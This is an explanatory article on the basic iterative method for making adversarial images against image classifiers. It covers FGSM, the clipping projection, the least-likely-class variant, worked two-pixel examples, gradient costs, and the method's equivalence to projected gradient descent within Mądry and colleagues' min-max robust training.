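# The basic iterative method (iterative FGSM), its first tests on printed images, and its relation to projected gradient descent

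## Adversarial images and how attacks on classifiers are measured

The basic iterative method is an algorithm for making adversarial images, pictures altered slightly and on purpose so that an image classifier mislabels them. It takes many small steps, each in a direction that makes the classifier do worse. After each step, it brings any pixel value that has changed by more than a fixed amount back within that limit. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (July 2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the method and tested whether adversarial images still mislead a classifier after they are printed and photographed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues described nearly the same procedure under the name projected gradient descent, a standard tool of numerical optimisation, and that name has largely replaced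 the older one.

Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of the usual methods for making adversarial images guarantees that the classifier will mislabel the result. They call the image "adversarial" whether or not it is mislabeled.

### From pixels to a loss

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, 270,000 numbers in all, and ordinary image files store each of them as a whole number from 0 to 255. A neural network combines these numbers with its weights, the adjustable numbers that training has settled, and produces one score per class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the last two steps. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that sum to one,

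pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the classifier's label is the class with the largest pᵢ. The literature treats these values as probabilities, though nothing forces them to match how often the classifier is right.

Training needs a single number for how badly the network does on an image X whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one true label per image is

J(X, y) = −log p(y | X).

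A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that image. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

Attackers want to change the predicted label, but they work by raising the loss because it varies smoothly with the pixels, while the label changes abruptly. But an attack can raise the loss considerably without causing an error. With 1,000 classes, a loss below log 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct label because the true class has more than half of the probability. A loss above log 1,000 (6.9) guarantees a wrong label because some other class must have a higher probability than the true one. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong.

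### The gradient for the pixels

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. Back-propagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, starting from the loss. Continuing the same calculation back through the first layer to the image gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. These rates make up the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ(X, y).

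A network with a single layer shows both gradients side by side. Let the logit of class j be Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is a pixel value and wⱼᵢ a weight. The derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, eⱼ, is pⱼ − 1 for the true class and pⱼ for every other class. The chain rule then gives

∂J/∂wⱼᵢ = eⱼxᵢ  and  ∂J/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ eⱼwⱼᵢ.

The trainer uses the first expression to change the weights. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the second to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. In a deep network, back-propagation repeats the second calculation layer by layer and also multiplies by the slope of each layer's nonlinear function.

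Input gradients were used to visualize what image networks respond to before they became common in attacks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) mapped the pixels that most affect a class, using the derivative of the logit rather than of the loss. A single backward pass gave them the derivative for every pixel. Estimating these derivatives by changing one value at a time would take 270,000 trials for the picture described above.

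### The size of a change

An attack is of interest only if the altered image still looks like the original, and so the field needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner list three that researchers commonly use. The ℓ₀ distance counts the pixels that differ, and the ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. The max norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value:

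‖X′ − X‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 270,000 values by 8 produces a change with a max norm of 8 and a Euclidean length of about 4,160. Turning one white pixel black produces a max norm of 255 and a Euclidean length of about 442. The first change is about thirty times smaller than the second by max norm, but about nine times larger by Euclidean length. Carlini and Wagner hold that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

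The basic iterative method uses the max norm. If ε is the largest change allowed, each value may lie anywhere from ε below its original to ε above it, as long as it stays between 0 and 255. The images within these limits form a box around the original, called the ε-box. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for measuring change this way. An 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier's output should not change when every value moves by less than that. This argument covers only changes below one unit, and most experiments use much larger ones. Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to ε of 16 or less because a viewer perceives such changes as slight noise, if at all.

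Papers write ε on several scales, and the numbers are easy to misread:

| ε as written | In units of 0 to 255 | On a 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8 | 0.031 |
| 16/256 | 15.9 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3, pixels from 0 to 1 | 76.5 | 0.3 |

The first is a common budget for colour images. Dividing by 256 instead of 255 makes almost no difference. The third is used for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and would be very large for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the digits easily under perturbations of 0.25. Their paper also uses an ε of 0.007 for a photograph. This corresponds to one unit of the 8-bit file because GoogLeNet, the network under attack, first converts pixels to its own scale. On a 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be 1.8 units.

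### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. The methods discussed here require the weights in particular, since back-propagation cannot run without them. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit images and see the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these definitions in its guide to attacks on machine learning and calls everything in between "grey-box". It describes the white-box assumptions as very strong but justifies them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

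Black-box attackers can still use gradients by training a substitute network, making adversarial images against it with full knowledge of how it works, and submitting those images to the target. Images that also fool the target are said to transfer. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the idea that such attackers know nothing about the target, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess from its task what sort of pictures it was trained on.

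Attacks also differ in the error they aim for. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. (Biggio and Roli warn that an older literature uses "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.) The targeted task is harder, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Its difficulty depends on the target class, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

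The distinction matters more when there are many classes and some are similar. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such mistakes uninteresting and added a targeted version of their method, which aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image.

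### Scoring an attack

The ImageNet classification task has 1,000 classes and one correct label per photograph. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) point out in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the annotators chose. The organisers therefore let each algorithm name five classes per image and counted the answer correct if the label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that pass this test, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which the most probable class is the label. An attack can cause a top-1 error without causing a top-5 error, because a top-1 error requires only one wrong class to rank above the true class, while a top-5 error requires at least five.

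Networks also misclassify unaltered images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured a top-1 accuracy of 78.4% and a top-5 accuracy of 94.0% for Inception v3 on clean ImageNet images, so the network's top prediction was wrong for more than a fifth of them. Accuracy under attack is therefore meaningful only when compared with accuracy on clean images. Some measures avoid the need for this comparison by counting only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

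There is a deeper difference in how researchers pose the attack itself. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, divide gradient attacks into two families. Write δ for the change to the image. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(X + δ) ≠ y.

A fixed-budget attack takes the size as given and looks for the highest loss:

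maximise J(X + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The basic iterative method belongs to the second family, as do its one-step predecessor and projected gradient descent. (Other norms can replace the max norm in the constraint.)

Researchers usually score a minimum-norm attack by the mean or median size of the changes it finds, and a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at the chosen ε. The two scores are connected by a curve that shows, for each ε, the share of images on which the attack causes an error with a change no larger than ε. The median change is the ε at which this curve crosses one half, and the success rate at ε = 8 is the curve's height at 8. Cinà and colleagues complain that papers tend to report one score or the other, which prevents direct comparison. An attack that still fails when the budget is very large also probably has a problem in its code or its gradients, which a result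 at ε = 8 alone would not reveal.

In both families, one successful adversarial image proves that the network makes an error within the given distance, while a failed attack proves only that this attack did not find such an error. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a network's robustness, which may be of no use if the attacks are weak and fail often.

### The L-BFGS attack and its successors

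Attacks on learned classifiers predate the deep networks that made them well known. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Work on attacking deep image networks began in December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) coined the term "adversarial examples". Battista Biggio and colleagues independently published a gradient attack on other classifiers the same year.

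Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in the minimum-norm form, with a target. Given an image x with values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, they sought the change r of least Euclidean length for which the network labels x + r as l. They could not solve this exactly, so they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖ + J(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term favours small changes and the second favours the target label, with the constant c setting the balance. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. Since nobody knows the right c in advance, they had to search over it, solving the problem afresh for each value.

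The method found an adversarial image for every sample tested, on every network studied. In one demonstration, changes too faint to see caused photographs of quite different things to all be classified as "ostrich". Random noise caused far fewer errors. On MNIST, about half the digits were still classified correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 left none classified correctly. The adversarial images also fooled other networks to some extent. Those made for one small network caused an error rate of 26.2% on a network with a different architecture trained on the same data, and 5.9% on a network trained on the other half of the data. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused an error rate of less than 3%.

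What invited cheaper methods was mainly the wish to train on such images. Szegedy and colleagues had kept a constantly refreshed pool of them in the training set of a small MNIST network and brought its error below 1.2%, from 1.6% with a conventional method. But training of this kind needs new adversarial images all the time, as the weights change, and L-BFGS needs repeated optimisations for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues judged it impractical for that reason. Their fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in one step and needs a single input gradient. The later attacks spend some of that saving on more steps:

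- **December 2013:** Szegedy and colleagues find adversarial images for deep networks with L-BFGS.
- **December 2014:** Goodfellow and colleagues introduce the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).
- **July 2016:** Kurakin and colleagues introduce the basic iterative method and test printed adversarial images.
- **November 2016:** The same three authors, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, carry adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial images made against the network's current weights, over to ImageNet.
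- **June 2017:** Mądry and colleagues present projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack inside a min-max training problem.

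## Theory: from one gradient step to many small ones

A fixed-budget attack searches for the highest loss inside the ε-box. A deep network's loss depends on several hundred thousand pixel values in a complicated way, so finding its exact maximum is impractical at ordinary network sizes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the loss with a linear function, whose maximum can be found with one line of algebra. The basic iterative method repeats this replacement after every small step.

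### The fast gradient sign method

Let gᵢ be the entry of the input gradient for pixel value i at the original image X, and δᵢ the change to that value. Close to X the loss is nearly linear:

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker cannot affect J(X, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Where it is zero the choice makes no difference, and the sign function, which is zero at zero, leaves the pixel alone. Together these choices give

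X′ = X + ε sign(∇ₓJ(X, y)),

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. Lecture notes by Chan (2020) present FGSM in this way, as the exact solution of a linearised problem. Any shortfall therefore comes from the linearisation.

The step uses the sign of the gradient because the budget is a max norm, which limits each pixel's change separately. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient. Under a Euclidean budget, the best change is proportional to the gradient, so pixels with small gradients hardly move.

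The formula can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255, for example by raising a white pixel with a positive gradient above 255. Implementations usually clip such values back to the range, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) do in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

### Logistic regression, where one step is exact

Logistic regression is a classifier with two classes and a single linear score. Write the label y as 1 or −1, and let the probability of class 1 be σ(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss is

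J = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

A change δ adds −y(w·δ) to the exponent, and the loss rises exactly when the exponent does. Maximizing the loss over the box therefore means maximizing −y(w·δ), which is linear in δ. The solution is δ = −εy sign(w), which raises the exponent by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. The input gradient is a positive multiple of −yw, so FGSM chooses the same δ. Because the loss is nonlinear, the linear estimate of its rise is wrong, but FGSM still finds the true maximum for every ε.

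Goodfellow and colleagues use this to write the loss under the worst possible attack in closed form:

log(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b))).

The version printed in their paper is correct only for y = 1. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale. Since one step is exact here, no other attack with the same ε could have produced more errors.

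With three or more classes, even a linear classifier loses this property, because one change to the image usually cannot line up with the weights of every class. Two weaker facts still hold because the cross-entropy of linear scores is a convex function of the pixels: the loss rises by at least as much as the linear estimate, and the highest loss lies at a corner of the box. FGSM always moves to a corner, but it may not be the one with the highest loss. Neither of these two facts holds in a deep network.

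### Why tiny changes add up

FGSM works with changes too small to see because there are so many of them. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by

ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = εmn.

The max norm of the change remains ε however many inputs there are, while its effect on the unit grows in proportion to n.

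A 299 by 299 colour image, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 values. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01 and ε is 0.007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the weighted sum shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 268,203, or about 18.8. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has mean zero and standard deviation 0.007 × 0.01 × √268,203, or about 0.036. The aligned shift is about 518 times this standard deviation, although both changes have the same max norm and Euclidean length.

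This difference explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum and often lowers the loss. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that training a network on random-sign changes of size ε gave no protection against FGSM.

The calculation somewhat overstates the attack's effect. It keeps the weights at 0.01 regardless of the number of inputs, but units with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the effect grows only as √n. Also, each first-layer unit in an image network normally takes its inputs from a small patch rather than the whole picture. The argument applies to a deep network only if the network's overall response, from pixels to logits, is close to linear.

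Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave almost linearly. Most are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, or from other parts that designers keep nearly linear to make training easier. They plotted the ten logits of an MNIST network while moving one image along its FGSM direction. The logits followed straight lines with a few bends, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. They concluded that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches.

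If the signs of the gradient were the same throughout the box, an iterated attack would move every pixel in the same direction at each step and end at the corner that FGSM reaches in one step, so there would be no reason to take more than one.

### How the gradient changes inside the box

*Reverse Engineering ℓₚ Attacks* (2022) describes how a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions with flat sides, and how the logits inside each region are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Each logit's gradient is therefore constant within a region and jumps at the border. The gradient of the loss also changes within a region, because it combines the logits' gradients with weights that depend on the current probabilities.

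To see what this does to a long step, add the next term of the Taylor series:

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for pixel i changes with pixel j. (This treats the loss as smooth, which a ReLU network is only approximately.) Doubling the length of a step doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term. A step of 16 units thus has sixteen times as much curvature error, relative to the gain it promises, as a step of one unit.

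We can measure how far real networks depart from linearity by comparing one-step and iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues did this with 1,000 images and an ordinarily trained Inception v3. On average, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the iterative attack's loss. (They wrote "within 19%", but they treat a lower figure as worse, so the number must be a ratio.) They also measured the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and found an average of 0.13. If both attacks had moved every value by the full ε, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they moved about 56% of the values in the same direction, when chance alone gives 50%. Such weak agreement would be unlikely if the loss were nearly linear at this scale.

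In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) measured how much the gradient changed from step to step in ResNet-18, a small image network. They measured it at the output of each of 18 layers rather than at the pixels. Between the earliest steps, the gradient changed by 38% to 77% of its length, depending on the layer. In a network trained on adversarial images, the range was 6% to 40%. They conclude that the gradients soon stabilize and that much of the repeated computation is redundant. Their figures support this better for the adversarially trained network, because in the ordinary one the gradient at seven of the 18 layers was still changing by more than half of its length at the last step they list.

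Changes of this size can make the original gradient a poor guide to the worst images. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so under the linear approximation they should lower the loss. They also found that the correlation with the original gradient weakened as the perturbations grew, which limits the claim that direction is what matters.

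A long step can also overshoot, even when its direction is good. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case in a network trained on FGSM images with ε fixed at 8/255. The network's accuracy dropped sharply under FGSM at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, because the larger steps along the same line had passed over the region of errors. For such networks, some one-step images have a lower loss than the clean image, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these "abnormal adversarial examples". Training on FGSM makes the problem much worse, but the fixed step length is a weakness with any network. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes more generally that a method that always moves by exactly ε leaves most of the box unexplored.

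### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues deal with a changing gradient by computing it again after every small step. The attack starts at the original image, X₀ = X, and repeats

Xₜ₊₁ = Clip{Xₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(Xₜ, y))}.

Each round runs the current image through the network, back-propagates to get the gradient at that image, moves every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clips the result. For a pixel value that was xᵢ in the original image and is x′ᵢ after the step, the clipping function is

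Clip{x′ᵢ} = min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}.

The inner part raises any value below xᵢ − ε or below 0 to the higher of those two limits. The outer part lowers any value above xᵢ + ε or above 255 to the lower of those two. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that starts at 250 anywhere from 242 to 255. The limits always refer to the original image, so errors cannot accumulate from step to step and carry the attack out of the box. In optimisation, this clipping is an example of a projection. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by the same three authors, restates the function without the limits of 0 and 255. Taken literally, that version could produce a value of 258, which an ordinary image file cannot store.

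"Adversarial examples in the physical world" sets the step size α to 1, the smallest change to a pixel value that an 8-bit image file can record. If ε is also a whole number, every intermediate image consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can save the result without rounding away any of the perturbation.

For the number of iterations they chose

min(ε + 4, 1.25ε),

which is 5 for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Above 16 the first expression is the smaller one, so ε = 32 takes 36 iterations. The authors call the rule heuristic. They wanted enough steps for the attack to reach the edge of the box, but few enough to keep the cost of the experiments manageable.

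The rule allows few extra steps. With steps of 1, a pixel needs ε steps in the same direction to reach its limit, and each step the other way adds two to the total, the step itself and one to undo it. A pixel can take two steps in the wrong direction and still reach its limit when ε is 16, one when ε is 8, and none when ε is 4. A pixel whose gradient changes sign more often will end up inside its range. The loss may be highest there, or the attack may have run out of steps.

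Later authors usually do not fix the step size. Tramèr and colleagues, who call the method I-FGSM, require α to be at least ε divided by the number of steps, because with smaller steps a pixel could never reach its limit. The original settings exceed this minimum by a quarter for ε up to 16. *GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, still uses iterative FGSM as a baseline and adds an upper bound of α = ε, at which a single iteration is the same as FGSM.

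Each step of the basic iterative method is an FGSM step of size α, so the method is perhaps more accurately described as using the same linear approximation as FGSM, but over a shorter distance at each step. Kurakin and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, writing that one-step methods often rely on a linear approximation while iterative methods typically need no approximation of the model.

### An example with two pixels

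An image with only two pixel values is small enough to follow by hand. Let d₁ and d₂ be their offsets from the original, with ε = 4 and α = 1, and assume that the limits of 0 and 255 are far away. Suppose that the loss, counted from its value on the clean image, is

d₁ + 3d₂ − d₂².

The gradient is (1, 3 − 2d₂). Raising the first pixel always increases the loss, while raising the second increases it until d₂ reaches 1.5 and decreases it after that.

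The gradient at the start is (1, 3), so FGSM raises both pixels by 4. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 4 + 12 = 16. The actual loss at (4, 4) is 4 + 12 − 16 = 0, the same as at the start, because the curvature cancels the whole gain.

The basic iterative method takes min(8, 5) = 5 steps:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Offsets after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
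| 1 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 5 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (4, 1) | 6 |

The last step would have taken the first pixel to 5, but clipping brings it back to 4. From the second step on, d₂ alternates between 2 and 1. The gradient always points towards 1.5, but a constant step of 1 overshoots it every time.

The true maximum is 6.25, at (4, 1.5), so the attack falls short by 0.25. Halving α to 0.5 would close the gap. The second pixel would reach 1.5 on the third step and stay there, since its gradient would be zero, and the first pixel would reach 4 on the eighth step. The attack would then need eight gradients instead of five. An 8-bit file also could not store the resulting image, because it holds only whole-number brightness values. The highest loss at whole-number offsets is 6, which the attack already reaches.

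The final point (4, 1) is on an edge of the box but not at a corner. FGSM cannot reach such a point because it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Here it lands on the best of the four corners, since the other three have losses of −8, −24 and −32. Its direction was right, but its step was too long. With a budget of 2 instead of 4, FGSM would have stopped at (2, 2) with a loss of 4, so a larger budget can make a one-step attack weaker. Kurakin and colleagues found that on real images at ε = 32, the iterative methods also ended away from the corners and did not always reach even the border of the box. Their perturbations looked finer than those of FGSM.

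Repeating large steps would not have helped much. With α = 4, the attack moves to (4, 4), then to (4, 0), then back to (4, 4), and the loss alternates between 0 and 4.

The example is easier for the method in one respect, because its loss has a single peak. A real loss surface can have many, and a procedure that climbs from one starting point may stop at a low peak. The usual precaution is to start from random points in the box, but the basic iterative method does not do this.

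### Aiming at the least likely class

Both FGSM and the basic iterative method raise the loss of the true class without specifying which wrong class the model should predict instead. Kurakin and colleagues consider this adequate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have few classes, all quite distinct, but on ImageNet it leads to confusions between breeds of sled dog, which they wanted to avoid.

The input gradient of a single-layer network, Σⱼ eⱼwⱼᵢ, shows why such confusions are likely. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.90 for "husky" and 0.09 for "malamute", and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the 998 other classes. The weights eⱼ are then −0.10 for the husky score, 0.09 for the malamute score, and 0.01 for all the others together. Nine tenths of the push towards wrong classes goes to the malamute because it was already the runner-up.

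The iterative least-likely class method aims elsewhere. It picks its target from the clean image X,

y_LL = the class y with the smallest p(y | X),

and keeps this target throughout. For a well-trained network the target usually has little in common with the true class, so that a success means, for instance, taking a dog for an aeroplane. The attack then tries to make log p(y_LL | X) as large as possible. Since J = −log p, this means making J(X, y_LL) as small as possible, and the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

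Xₜ₊₁ = Clip{Xₜ − α sign(∇ₓJ(Xₜ, y_LL))}.

The targeted attack decreases the loss for the target class instead of increasing the loss for the true class. It uses the same clipping, step size and number of iterations as the untargeted attack.

In the husky example, the first step now follows a direction that puts a weight of nearly 1 on the target's score, −0.90 on the husky score and −0.09 on the malamute score, so it pushes both sled-dog scores down at once. The single-layer formula is only a guide to what deep networks do, but it suggests why a harder goal can also be an effective way to stop a network from predicting the true class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that the iterated method causes errors on more than 99% of images.

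The method also has a one-step form, X − ε sign(∇ₓJ(X, y_LL)), just as FGSM is the one-step form of the basic iterative method. Tramèr and colleagues used this one-step attack to compare losses. Neither form needs the true label, but FGSM and the basic iterative method do. In those two attacks, an attacker without the true label can use the network's prediction instead, which matches the true label whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly.

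### The price in gradients

The computation these attacks require is naturally measured by the number of input gradients they compute. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the other steps, such as taking signs and clipping, require negligible computation by comparison.

| Attack | Gradients per image at ε = 4 | at ε = 8 | at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
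| One-step least-likely class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Choosing the least likely class adds nothing, because the first forward pass already yields all the probabilities.

Hou and colleagues estimate that attacks of 20 to 100 steps take 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once, which implies that a backward pass takes as much as a forward pass. By that estimate, FGSM takes twice as much computation as a classification, and the basic iterative method at ε = 16 takes forty times as much. For each network, attacking the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that Kurakin and colleagues used therefore requires 50,000 gradients with FGSM and a million with the basic iterative method. An attacker can process many images in parallel, but the steps for any one image must run in sequence because each gradient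 depends on the image produced by the previous step.

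## Theory: how the basic iterative method relates to projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent is a general method for minimising a function over a limited set of points. It takes a step against the gradient and, if the step has left the set, projects the result back by moving to the nearest point in the set. An attacker wants a high loss, so the steps go up the gradient of the loss, which is the same as going down the gradient of its negative. The basic iterative method fits this description, with the ε-box as the set and clipping as the projection, except that its step uses only the sign of the gradient. Its starting point also differs from that of the attack that Mądry and colleagues made popular.

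### Clipping as a projection

For pixel value i, let lᵢ = max{0, xᵢ − ε} be the lowest allowed value and uᵢ = min{255, xᵢ + ε} the highest. Suppose a step has taken the image to a point z, which may lie outside these limits. The projection of z is the point v of the box at the smallest Euclidean distance from it, so v minimises

Σᵢ (vᵢ − zᵢ)²  subject to  lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i.

Each term and each constraint involves only one pixel value, so each vᵢ has its own small problem. If zᵢ lies within its limits, vᵢ = zᵢ makes the term zero. If zᵢ is below lᵢ, the nearest allowed value is lᵢ, and if it is above uᵢ, the nearest is uᵢ. One formula covers all three cases:

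vᵢ = min{uᵢ, max{lᵢ, zᵢ}}.

This is the clipping function of Kurakin and colleagues with its limits grouped differently. Mądry and colleagues write their update with a projection Π onto the allowed set:

Xₜ₊₁ = Π{Xₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(Xₜ, y))}.

With the ε-box as the allowed set, Π is Clip, and the two update rules are the same.

Mądry and colleagues call multi-step FGSM "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative loss. Their printed formula takes the gradient at the original image, x, where they clearly mean the current image, xₜ. Read literally, the formula would only move an attack from the original image to the same corner as FGSM, in more steps. For the method, they cite *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, not the July paper that introduced it.

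Clipping each value is the same as projecting onto the allowed set only because that set is a box. If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, the projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. With ε = 1, a perturbation of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping each value to 1 would give (1, 1), whose length of about 1.41 exceeds the limit.

### The sign step as steepest ascent

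Textbook projected gradient descent adds a multiple of the gradient, η∇ₓJ, where η is a fixed step size. The attacks discussed here add α sign(∇ₓJ). Each step is in the direction of steepest ascent, but under a different measure of step length.

Under the max norm, as in the derivation of FGSM, the sign step raises the linear estimate of the loss the most. Zhang (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks*, a university lecture, gets this result from Hölder's inequality, which for a gradient g and a step v reads

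Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ ≤ ‖v‖∞ Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

The two sides are equal when v = α sign(g). Zhang applies this argument to FGSM's single step, but it also holds for each small step of an iterated attack. If the limit is on the step's Euclidean norm instead, the best step is α g/‖g‖₂.

The raw gradient also differs from its sign in size. In the single-layer network, the weights eⱼ in the input gradient shrink towards zero as the network becomes confident of the true class. The weight for that class is −0.5 when its probability is 0.5, but −0.0001 when its probability is 0.9999, so a raw gradient step would be thousands of times shorter. Carlini and Wagner found a similar problem with an objective based on the cross-entropy, whose average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ near a valid image and about 500,000 times larger, 2⁻¹, at the closest adversarial image. No single η suits both points. A sign step has the same length at both,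 and multiplying the loss by any positive constant leaves the attack unchanged. Mądry and colleagues give a similar practical reason for using sign steps, which is that they make the step size easier to choose.

The drawback is that a sign step does not get shorter near a maximum. In the two-pixel example, where the loss is d₁ + 3d₂ − d₂², the basic iterative method ended at a loss of 6 with d₂ jumping between 1 and 2. Textbook projected gradient descent with η = 0.5 moves d₂ to 1.5 in its first step, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and d₂ stays there because its gradient is then zero. The other pixel gains 0.5 per step and reaches its limit of 4 on the eighth step. The attack is then at the true maximum, 6.25, and stays there. Textbook convergence proofs cover concave losses like this one, but the sign version with α = 1 does not converge on it, so those proofs do not carry over to the basic iterative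 method even when the loss is concave.

### The min-max problem

The main theoretical contribution of Mądry and colleagues concerns training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They let an attacker alter each image first, and look for the weights that do best against the worst alteration:

min_θ ρ(θ),  where  ρ(θ) = E[ max_δ J(θ, X + δ, y) ].

The average E is over images and their labels, and the maximum is over the allowed perturbations δ, here those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. An attack tries to solve the inner maximisation for one image with the weights fixed, while the outer minimisation trains the network to be robust. FGSM, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent all approximately solve the inner problem. Training on FGSM images amounts to replacing the inner loss with its linear approximation.

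This formulation is appealing because a small ρ is a guarantee against every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has invented. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, ensures a correct label, so an attack can succeed only on images whose worst-case loss is at least that high. If ρ, the average worst-case loss, were 0.07, this could be true of at most about a tenth of images, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.07.

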